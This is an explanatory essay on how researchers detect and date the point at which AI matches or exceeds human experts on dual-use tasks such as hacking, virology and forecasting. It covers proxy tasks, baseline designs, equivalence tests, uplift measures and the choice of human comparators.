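# Measuring when AI matches or exceeds human experts at harmful tasks

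## What a crossover is and how one is detected

In research on AI risks, a crossover is the point when AI performance on a task first equals or passes that of a stated group of humans under stated conditions. Most of the tasks that worry these researchers are dual-use, meaning that the same skills serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Someone who can find a security flaw in a company's network can patch it or break in, and someone who writes persuasive email can raise money for a hospital or run a phishing campaign, which tricks people into clicking a malicious link or handing over a password. AI systems have grown much better at such tasks, and researchers try to establish when they match skilled people and whether that date can be predicted.

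The definition of a crossover includes the humans being compared and the conditions of the comparison because without them a crossover has no single date. AI could be better at hacking than students but not professionals, or better when both sides have an afternoon but not when they have a month.

### Why anyone wants the date

Safeguards take time to build, and developers have to decide whether to release a model before all the evidence is in. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. They release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. The tiers don't have to refer to human performance, but expert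 level is a natural choice for one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, notes that people in the field often treat expert level as the threshold for high competence.

Developers can't run these tests constantly either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the common workaround of setting the pass mark so that a model reaches it some months before it reaches the dangerous level. How well this buffer works depends on how accurately developers estimate the speed at which AI is approaching that level.

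Governments and defenders want to know when a crossover happens so they can plan, and confirmation a year late does little to help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how fast AI hacking skill is advancing partly to inform how governments prepare, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also works with the national cybersecurity agency, which advises businesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

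### Testing something safe instead

Researchers can't ask experts and AI systems to build a weapon, so they compare them on a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the harmful one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyber harm, says that researchers must be able to run the proxy task and that performance on it must correlate with the ability they want to measure. The template's example is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a player exploits a weakness in a practice system to find a hidden string of text.

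The second requirement is much harder to check than the first. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that scores on proxies don't always predict what happens in real settings. They suggest that before anyone extends a result to a dangerous task, scores on the proxy should predict scores on other, similar tasks with an R² above 0.25 on fresh data. That threshold seems fairly low for a claim about weapons, because a proxy could pass it and still leave nearly three quarters of the variation in the other scores unexplained.

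The Virology Capabilities Test, a proxy for hazardous virology work, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a new model, Beam, got 52% of the questions right, against a human-expert reference of 21.1%. On this proxy, the crossover is well in the past. The score alone can't establish whether AI has also passed experts at the work the test leaves out.

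Forecasting things like next month's inflation is a good way to study how crossovers work without studying anything dangerous. It also has an unusually well-defined group of top human performers, the superforecasters, who are selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give three reasons for measuring forecasting ability. Forecasting draws on many skills at once (gathering data, weighing causes, handling probabilities), so they consider it a valuable proxy for general intelligence. Good forecasts are also useful in themselves. Finally, no model can have memorised the answer to a question about an event that hasn't happened yet.

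### The gap between two moving scores

Write A(t) for the AI's score on a task at time t and H(t) for the score of the chosen humans. The gap is

g(t) = A(t) − H(t)

and the crossover is the first time at which g(t), having been negative, reaches zero. (On some measures a lower score is better, in which case the sign flips.) The AI score usually means the best system available at the time.

H can change over time. Bastani and colleagues point out that superforecasters may get better, including by using AI themselves. As an invented example, suppose AI scores 40, experts score 60, and AI gains 10 points a year. If the experts' score stays the same, the crossover comes in two years. If they gain 2 points a year, it comes in two and a half years, and if they gain 10, it never comes. Because using AI could raise experts' scores, a study has to state whether they may use it. *TasteVal* (2026),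 a test of judgement in planning AI experiments, gave its experts an AI coding assistant but barred them from using AI to design the experiments or interpret the results.

A(t) is also hard to measure, because a model's score depends on how much effort went into improving its performance, so a measured value is best read as a lower bound. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a hacking benchmark on which a published result gave GPT-4o a success rate of up to 40%. Another team then spent five weeks improving the software around the same model and reached 92%. If human experts had scored 70%, the crossover would have happened during those five weeks without the release of a new model.

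### Four designs

The most direct design is a head-to-head trial, in which AI systems and people attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, and researchers repeat the trial as new systems come out. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov ran one such round by entering AI agents in a live capture-the-flag contest with 403 registered teams, 20 challenges and a 48-hour limit. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. One round gives a single value of g(t). A series of rounds places the crossover between the last round that AI lost and the first that it drew or won, so the date can't be more precise than the interval between rounds. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs its human-against-AI contests every quarter, which is about as often as anyone manages. More frequent rounds are difficult mostly because, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, a large human study can take months,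 while models advance from week to week. The tasks also usually change between rounds, so if AI does better in June than in March, the June questions may just have suited it.

A frozen baseline avoids most of the expense. Researchers measure the humans once and compare every later AI system with that one measurement. The virology comparison works this way, and so does ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, collected forecasts from experts and from the general public on 200 questions, and AI systems have chased those human scores ever since. The design can place a new model within weeks of its release. But it replaces H(t) with H at one past date, so if the humans have improved in the meantime, the crossover that it reports comes too early. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* presses this objection against ForecastBench, whose superforecasters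 last took part in 2024. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer.)

Freezing the human baseline matters less when the gap between the human and AI scores is large. Virology experts, for example, would have to more than double their score to match Beam, and nobody expects that. But when the two scores are nearly level, a small improvement among the humans is enough to reverse the order. A frozen baseline is therefore least trustworthy near the crossover, where people most want to use it.

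A percentile design compares AI with the spread of individual human results instead of a single human score. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose it for cognitive tests in general. They would give a large human sample the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI, then compute the percentage of people the AI outperforms. This shows AI passing people one by one, whereas a comparison of averages would show no crossover until the averages met. However, the percentile depends on who is in the sample. The best AI entry in the March 2025 contest finished 20th, which put it in the top 5% of registered teams but the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved anything. In a second, much larger contest, the best agent was in the top 10% of registered teams, or the top 21% of those that solved at least one challenge. Both contests also ranked teams rather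 than individuals. Dating a crossover from such a ranking requires first deciding which top percentage counts as expert.

The remaining design grades tasks by human working time. AISI assigns each of its hacking tasks the time an expert would need, then estimates how long a task an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes at 80% success. This measure can keep rising for years, so it is well suited to tracking trends. But it can't show a crossover, because it includes no human success rate to compare with the AI's. An AI that reliably finishes eight-hour tasks has not necessarily outperformed an expert given eight hours. AISI also notes that its trend can't be used to predict when AI will reach a particular capability threshold. Most of the task times are experts' estimates, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of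 the tasks.

### "No difference", parity and superiority

When a well-run study finds that AI and human experts get similar scores, people regularly confuse three different claims about the result.

In an invented trial, the AI succeeds in 48 of 100 attempts and experts succeed in 50 of 100, a difference of −2 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for how far chance could move that difference. Each success rate p, from n attempts, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 5 points for both groups here. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, about 14 points, to either side of the difference, so it runs from about −16 to +12 points.

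Zero lies inside that interval, so a paper could truthfully report "no significant difference", which means only that the trial failed to detect a gap. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that such a result can occur either because there is no meaningful difference or because the sample was too small to reveal one. The invented trial is compatible with an AI that is far worse than the experts and with one that is clearly better.

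Parity is a stronger claim, which means that AI and human performance differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. Showing it requires an equivalence test. Researchers usually run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the AI is worse than the humans by more than the margin, and one of the hypothesis that it is better by more than the margin. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they may claim parity. Equivalently, they can check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin (90% because each side gets its own 5%). With a margin of 5 points, the invented trial fails this test because its 90% interval runs from about −14 to +10.

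Narrowing the 95% interval to plus or minus 5 points requires about 770 attempts per group. Even that doesn't establish parity if the observed difference stays at −2, because the 90% interval then runs from about −6 to +2, which extends below −5. Keeping the interval above −5 would take roughly 1,500 attempts per group. Giving both sides the same tasks and comparing them task by task requires fewer attempts. If the AI and the experts tend to find the same tasks hard, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, Miller's formula for paired data reduces the 770 to about 385. All of these figures assume independent attempts, however, and ten attempts by one expert provide less information than one attempt by each of ten experts. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error.

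The margin has to be chosen before the results are known, because almost any result passes if the margin is wide enough. With a margin of 15 points, the invented trial would have shown "parity". Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets the margin at the smallest difference that anyone would care about. For phishing, that might be the number of extra clicks per hundred emails that would lead a company to change its defences.

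Superiority means that the AI performs better than the experts, and showing it requires an interval for the difference that lies wholly above zero. An AI can show superiority and parity at once. If it leads by 2 points, give or take 1, it is both better than the experts and within 5 points of them. An interval does not correct for a bad human sample, however. Claims of "super-human" AI are common, but Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Position* and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure such differences robustly.

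In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. For the top system, a test of the hypothesis of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which means it found no significant difference. The institute's "likely" is a reasonable reading of the trend, but a high p-value doesn't establish parity unless the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy also fits within an equivalence margin.

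Less rigorous testing makes parity easier to find. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) makes this point about drug trials that try to show a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an old one. A test that is too easy has the same effect, because it can't distinguish stronger performers from weaker ones. If AI and experts both succeed 98% of the time, with 100 attempts per group, the 90% interval for the difference between them is only about 3 points either way, which is narrow enough to conclude parity within 5 points. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) adds that parity doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next. If one model comes within 5 points of the experts, and its successor comes within 5 points of that model, the successor could still be nearly 10 points from the experts.

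For a decision about safeguards, the burden of proof should arguably be reversed, because Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger does more harm than a false alarm. A developer who wants to treat the crossover as not yet reached should then have to show that the AI is worse, with the top of the interval below zero. In the invented trial, the top is +12, so the developer would not meet this standard.

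Repeated testing creates the opposite error, because a crossover is by definition the first time the AI matches the experts. Suppose the AI's true success rate is 42% and the experts' is 50%. With 100 attempts each, the AI will tie or win by chance in about one trial in seven. Over four such trials, each with new experts, the chance of at least one false crossover is close to even.

### Which expert, and which task

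Detecting a crossover also requires choosing a single number to represent the experts. The average is the easiest to estimate. *TasteVal* uses a stricter standard, the best human attempt on each task, and has at least two experts attempt each one. Because different experts may do best on different tasks, an AI could outscore every individual expert overall and still fall short of this standard.

The best expert score is a problematic threshold because it tends to rise with the number of experts tested. If experts' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of two will average about 56, the best of ten about 65 and the best of a hundred about 75. Testing more experts therefore tends to raise the score AI must reach for a crossover, even if the experts are no more skilled. Burnell and colleagues mention the best score in the sample as a stronger test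 than a high percentile, but caution that its uncertainty is difficult to quantify.

ForecastBench compares AI with the median of superforecasters' forecasts. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that a crowd's median is typically more accurate than any particular member of the crowd. An AI that matches the median's accuracy may therefore already be more accurate than most of the individual superforecasters.

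A crossover applies to a single task, and similar tasks can have very different crossover dates. AISI finds that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. Even within ForecastBench, AI matched superforecasters in May 2026 on questions generated from data series, but no system outranked them on questions from prediction platforms until July. In hacking, one of the agents that solved 19 of 20 challenges in Petrov and Volkov's first contest entered the second a week later and solved 5 of 62. About two thirds of the new challenges required interacting with other machines, which the agent wasn't built to do.

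## Three views of what a crossover shows

People who study crossovers draw three lessons from them. On the trend view, researchers can measure and date crossovers and usefully forecast them from trends. On the baseline view, the date a study reports depends mainly on which humans took part and how the researchers tested them. On the harm view, cost, scale and uplift (how much better people do a task with AI than without it) matter more than matching an expert, which is the wrong marker of danger. Few people hold only one of these views. AISI, for example, has published evidence that bears on all three.

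### The trend view

The trend view is that AI scores have risen steadily enough in several fields to give months of warning. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing more than 30 AI systems, has some of the best evidence for this. In 2022, AI models scored well below people with PhDs on AISI's open-ended biology questions. Models overtook the PhDs in early 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to 60% higher. Models first beat experts at written troubleshooting of lab experiments in mid-2024 and at troubleshooting from images in mid-2025, so someone who noticed the first result had about a year to prepare for the second.

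The record in coding goes back further. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, grades tasks by how long they take people, as AISI does for hacking. It calls the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate the AI's time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best AI had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills AI research needs are still improving fast but are getting harder to measure. Progress in hacking looks similar. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. When AISI ran the calculation on METR's coding results, it got 4.2 months.

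Growth this fast makes errors in the human measurements less costly. Suppose the time horizon L grows as

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time. If researchers have mistimed the humans by a factor of k on every task, the date at which L reaches any given length moves by d × log₂(k). METR (2026) puts its error bars at roughly a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. That sounds terrible, but with a doubling time of four months, an error of a factor of two moves the date by only four months. A pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data supports this reasoning. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

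In forecasting, Scott Alexander used a trend to estimate when AI would match the best humans. His July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, starts with ratings from Metaculus, on which top professional forecasters scored about 36. Alexander extended the trend for ordinary AI models to July, added nine months of progress to allow for specialised forecasting software, and got about 31 for the best AI. AI had been gaining 0.9 points a month, so closing the 5-point gap would take about six months. Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity on ForecastBench. By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judged that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

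Some former doubters have come round too. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, now thinks they are close. (De Neufville has been working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.)

Alexander takes one objection to extending the line particularly seriously. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that in many fields humans already perform near the limit of what is possible, because the rest is chance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander disagrees but admits to having no decisive refutation, and proposes forecasting as the test case. If AI reaches the level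 of the best humans and then stops improving, Kapoor and Narayanan may be right about persuasion as well. If it keeps improving, there is less reason to expect a human-level ceiling elsewhere. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

The institutes that collect the data are more cautious than the people who extrapolate from it. AISI warns against reading its trends report as a forecast, and calls the exponential curve in its hacking work "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Two models released after its February estimate far exceeded the trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

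METR reports that its trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. It also found that time horizons vary by field, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.

A trend from coding may also not carry over to work that needs judgement, because models have improved most where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute says that its results fit parity better than outperformance, and that its statistical adjustment for the age of the human data gets less reliable over time. AISI does stand by the direction of change and the rough pace, which it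 describes as doubling over months rather than years.

### The baseline view

Good Judgment's reply to the Forecasting Research Institute is the clearest case for the baseline view. It objects that the 2024 data are old and that the superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment considers discussion and updating essential to how they normally work, and cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. If Good Judgment is right, the study measured skilled people working below their best, and "parity" means that AI has matched that weaker performance.

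If AI gains 0.9 points a month, as in Alexander's arithmetic, each extra point on the human score delays the crossover by a little over a month. If working in a team raised the professionals' score by 5 points, to take an invented figure, the crossover would be about eleven months away instead of about six. The choice of humans matters more when AI improves more slowly. At 0.3 points a month, the same 5 points would delay the crossover by well over a year.

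The choice of questions affects the date as well. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects objections that superforecasters raised in one of the Forecasting Research Institute's own surveys. One is that many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where AI benefits from having more data rather than better judgement. Another is that the benchmark's operators test multiple AI systems every two weeks, so one of them could eventually beat the human score by luck. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the experts or the public did. Good Judgment points out that many of the people who predicted an early date also thought it wouldn't mean much.

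Good Judgment has a commercial interest in its argument, but researchers without one make a similar argument about AI testing in general. Wei and colleagues call human baselines vital for interpreting AI scores, and want them to meet the standards of measurement theory, the study of what can be inferred from a score. A claim that AI is "super-human" might well be true, but if the researchers don't report who the humans were or how they were tested, nobody else can check it, and a second team with different humans could get a different crossover date.

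Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) go further in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, arguing that psychological and educational tests are calibrated to a particular human population, so the same score may mean something else when an AI gets it. For example, an exam might identify good doctors because students who remember the textbook usually understand it too. An AI could remember the textbook without understanding it, and a better sample of doctors wouldn't fix the problem. The argument is weaker for tasks with a real-world outcome. If a forecast comes true, it doesn't matter whether the forecaster resembles the people the test was designed for.

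### The harm view

People who hold the harm view focus on what people could do with an AI system. The world already has expert hackers, and most of them don't attack hospitals. An AI as skilled as they are might change little if few people can use it, while a much weaker system could be dangerous if it helps thousands of people cause harm they couldn't cause before.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, saw a change of this kind in hacking. In an earlier study, RAND had found no statistically significant uplift from the chatbots of 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to newer AI agents, which solved all of them at a total cost of less than $20. They emphasise that the models were publicly available and took no security expertise to use.

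Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to measure what AI adds. They divide the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it:

U = (human with AI) / (human alone)

The people without AI can still use ordinary tools such as web search, because an attacker could. A third group of trials tests the AI alone, to show whether the people contribute anything or just pass on its answers. If people can't do the task at all without AI but can with it, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues think this result deserves the highest level of scrutiny.

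Comparing an AI with experts can mislead in both directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose experts succeed at a task 60% of the time and an AI alone succeeds 30% of the time, so there has been no crossover. Novices succeed 5% of the time without the AI and 40% with it, so U is 8. On a second task with the same expert score, the AI succeeds 65% of the time, which is a crossover. But novices succeed at that task 50% of the time with a search engine and 60% with the AI, so U is only 1.2. Watching for crossovers would flag only the second task, even though the AI helps novices much more on the first.

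Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position from a different starting point in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They object to the convention that a problem counts as solved once AI working alone beats humans at it, mostly because they think this steers developers towards replacing workers. They also argue, in support, that testing whether AI could help someone make a weapon in effect means testing a person and an AI working together, so testing the AI alone "would greatly underestimate the risks".

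It could also overestimate them, because people may not know what to ask or may not recognise a good answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. Sperisen and colleagues note that tests of attack alone don't account for defenders, who can use AI too.

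Cost can matter even when AI is no better than the experts. Alexander, whose essay otherwise exemplifies the trend view, uses forecasting to explain why. One AI forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of human superforecasters could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. Even if AI never improved again, far more people could get an expert-quality forecast. AI that matched experts at a harmful skill would likewise make that skill available to far more people, which would be bad.

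The harm view therefore focuses on a different date, when a capability becomes cheap and easy enough for malicious people to use. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can use it in practice. Safeguards on the leading models can lengthen this buffer. A crossover in AISI's laboratory might mark the start of the buffer, but it doesn't show how long the buffer will last.

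### Where the views agree

The disagreement is narrower than it appears from the exchanges between the Forecasting Research Institute and Good Judgment. The institute lists the age of its human data as a caveat, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts, but it welcomes AI progress and uses AI in its work. AISI accepts that different experts could have been faster or slower than the ones it timed, but it keeps using human times because it considers them more objective than other measures of difficulty. Wei and colleagues want to improve human baselines rather than abolish them.

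ErnestScribbler's result means the trend and baseline views could both be partly right. Errors in the human times can put the whole line too high or too low without changing its slope much. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the error would grow with task length, which could also change the doubling time.

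People worried about harm also need trend data. Kulveit and colleagues would keep testing AI alone as a fast, cheap way to screen for basic capabilities, and save human trials for systems close to release. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using results from older models to learn how uplift rises with benchmark scores, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Developers would run a human trial as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift passed a set threshold. If this works, trend data would give people worried about harm an early warning.

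There is also wide agreement that current tests are getting too easy. The newest models AISI tested succeed at nearly all of its longest hacking tasks, and Sperisen and colleagues think hacking challenges like theirs may be approaching saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best systems. Both groups want tests in which someone actively defends the target.

### The questions on which they part

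Four disputes remain, and resolving one doesn't settle the others. For example, a trend could correctly predict when AI will pass a group of humans even if that group is the wrong comparison.

1. Were the humans the right ones? This covers their skill, their tools, whether they worked in teams and how recently anyone tested them. A live panel gives one check on a frozen baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of Metaculus professionals finished ahead of the best AI team, but by too little to rule out chance. Someone who holds the trend view can tolerate an imperfect panel if a better one would move the date by only a few months.

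2. Do the results survive stronger opponents and realistic conditions? An AI that persuades more people than a paid volunteer does might lose to a professional campaigner. One that breaks into an undefended practice network might fail when a security team is watching. If the AI's lead disappears under these conditions, the crossover was real but applied only to the easier version of the task.

3. Did trends predict crossovers before they happened? Anyone can draw a line through a crossover afterwards, so the evidence has to come from forecasts that people made in advance. Some of these were too slow. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded in March that predictions from January, based partly on METR's trend, already looked much too conservative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports the same problem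 with figures meant to represent a continuation of the trend. Errors in this direction are awkward for the trend view, because they use up the months of warning that it promises.

4. Does passing experts change the danger? If danger rises gradually as AI gets cheaper and easier to use, expert level is just one point along the way, and governments should watch uplift and cost instead. But some harmful tasks may have a step so difficult that no amount of help gets a novice past it until the AI can do that step as well as an expert. For those tasks, the crossover would be the right thing to watch.

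## Which humans count as experts, and under what conditions

Suppose that an AI scores 40 on a test at the start of 2024 and gains 10 points a year, while human scores stay the same. On this invented test, laypeople score 45, the median expert 60, the best expert 75 and a team of experts 80. The AI reaches a human score H at

date = 2024 + (H − 40) / 10

It therefore passes laypeople in mid-2024, the median expert at the start of 2026, the best expert in mid-2027 and the team at the start of 2028. On any of those dates, a journalist could truthfully report that AI had caught up with humans, even though the first date is three and a half years before the last.

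Each extra point on the human score delays the crossover by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Most other choices behind a human baseline also raise or lower the human score, so the same conversion applies to them.

| Choice | Later crossover | Earlier crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Specialists with proven skill | Laypeople, or experts on their own word |
| How many people (if the best score is the baseline) | Many | Few |
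| Which score represents them | Best individual, or a team | Average or median |
| Pay and preparation | High pay, paid study, practice | Flat fee, no practice |
| Time | As long as the job normally takes | A tight limit |
| Tools and colleagues | Everything experts normally use | Nothing but the test |
| AI use by the humans | AI that improves their answers | AI that worsens their answers |
| Items and scoring | A format that suits people; AI refusals count as failures | A format that suits AI; AI refusals don't count |

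### Who takes part

Burnell and colleagues want to place AI within the whole range of human ability, so they propose comparing it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. On a dual-use task, AI would pass that baseline very early, because most adults know almost nothing about hacking or virology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports Virology Capabilities Test scores of 5.1% for a group of only ten novices with internet access and 22.2% for virologists. An AI that scored 15% would have about three times the novices' score but would be clearly worse than the virologists. Persuasion researchers have a similar choice among ordinary volunteers, trained debaters and professional canvassers.

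*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based biology tasks with both benign and dual-use applications. It compared them with biologists who had a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of practical molecular biology and two years of programming, and it checked everyone's CV. These experts averaged 20% to 33% on the three tasks, and every AI agent beat the median expert. A CV is evidence of training more than of skill at a particular task, so the low scores could mean that the tasks were very hard or that the biologists weren't especially good at them. This is less of a problem with superforecasters, who qualify through their forecasting results.

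Between nine and 13 biologists attempted each task. On the task that nine attempted, their average score was 20%, give or take 9 points. In the hypothetical test above, an error of 9 points would move the crossover by nearly 11 months in either direction. Testing more people would reduce that error.

The best individual score rises with the number of people tested and can depend on very little data. In April 2026, SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a test of rare biological knowledge, the model outscored every expert except one, who had answered just two questions. Under a rule that AI must beat the best human, that person's score would have prevented a crossover.

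A team is usually harder to beat than an average individual, which is partly why Good Judgment objects that the 2024 superforecaster panel worked largely alone. But the toughest baseline isn't always the most useful one. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) warns that AI companies are starting to set their thresholds for concern so high that real virologists would fall below them, even though those virologists have enough skill to cause serious harm. That warning seems logically right to me, because decisions about when to add safeguards should be based on the least skilled expert who could do the damage, even if calling an AI "superhuman" should require beating the best people available.

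### Pay, time and tools

Liu and colleagues paid experts $200 for each task they finished, with a limit of five hours per task. That is $40 an hour for someone who used all the time, as many apparently did, since the experts spent 175 hours in total on roughly 35 attempts. They might well have scored higher with a longer limit.

*TasteVal*, which tests judgement in planning AI experiments, gave its experts much more generous conditions. It counts their time at $119 an hour, and the median expert worked for 67 hours. Each expert also got four to 16 hours of paid reading on the relevant field before starting. The best AI, Claude Opus 5.5, still needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human attempt to reach the same score, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37 times for that advantage. A crossover is more convincing when the experts were well prepared than when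 they had only just seen the instructions.

Even these experts were still learning the format while the test ran. They had to describe each experiment to an AI coding assistant, and an automated monitor rejected descriptions that broke the rules, usually because they were too vague. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejections didn't use up the experts' computing budget, so they may not have hurt the experts much. But on a test with a short time limit, unfamiliarity with the format could lower the human score considerably.

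The clearest measurement of how much conditions matter comes from a harmless task, answering questions about images. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 153 people and 20 AI models. People got 67% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the models beat the humans under the first condition but only six did under the second, so whether the other seven beat humans depended on how the researchers tested the people.

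No hacking test would limit people to 80 milliseconds, so the size of that effect may not carry over to harmful tasks. But the conditions also interacted. Showing the question first added 5.2 points when people had unlimited time and only 1.8 points when they had a glimpse. A researcher therefore can't measure the effects of time and instructions separately and add them up.

Tools can matter even more. The published human score on one image test was nearly 99%, but people tested by Kang and colleagues scored only 61% on a sample of the same questions, even under the best of the study's conditions. The two studies used different answer formats, so the comparison is rough. Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see, because participants saw a fixed-size image and couldn't zoom in. On the invented test, a difference of 38 points would move the crossover by almost four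 years.

The study recommends giving people and models the same items, answer options and scoring. In a separate part of the study, replacing a choice between two answers with the original answer options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26. Dual-use tasks are also harder to score because AI models sometimes refuse to do them. Liu and colleagues exclude refusals from their main scores, which makes sense for estimating what a model can do. Counting refusals as failures would put the crossover later and better reflect what an ordinary user gets.

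### What published baselines report

Wei and colleagues, who reviewed 115 human baselines, wanted a general standard for making these choices. They combined methods that psychology, economics and political science use to measure differences between groups of people with research on AI evaluation. From these they developed a framework of recommendations, which they condensed into a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines.

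The published baselines had two common faults when assessed against the checklist. Many studies tested too few people. Others gave the humans and the AI different tasks but presented them as the same. Testing more people would fix only the first fault, because it would make the human score more precise without making the tasks match.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualified them, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. If a report has no human baseline, it should explain why. A second standard, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), asks for similar information and for any limits on comparability that the researchers could not remove.

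Reports often leave these details out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM and found that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely. Kang and colleagues looked at 101 reports introducing image-question tests. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit. They point out that missing documentation doesn't prove the studies were careless.

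### Humans who use AI

Participants in a human baseline may secretly use AI to do the task, in which case the results don't measure human performance alone. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys with 250 participants in July and August 2025, and recorded keystrokes and pasting to detect AI-written answers. They estimated that under 10% of participants used AI on Prolific, a recruitment site for research studies, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They could not confirm which answers AI had written, but detection errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

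The effect on a crossover is less obvious than it looks. Suppose a share c of participants paste in answers from the same AI that the researchers are testing, and that A and H are the true average scores of the AI and the humans. The measured human score is (1 − c)H + cA, so the measured gap is

A − [(1 − c)H + cA] = (1 − c)(A − H)

The measured gap shrinks but keeps its sign, so the crossover date stays the same but becomes much harder to detect. If 80% of participants paste in AI answers, the gap falls to a fifth of its true size, and researchers need roughly 25 times as many attempts to detect it.

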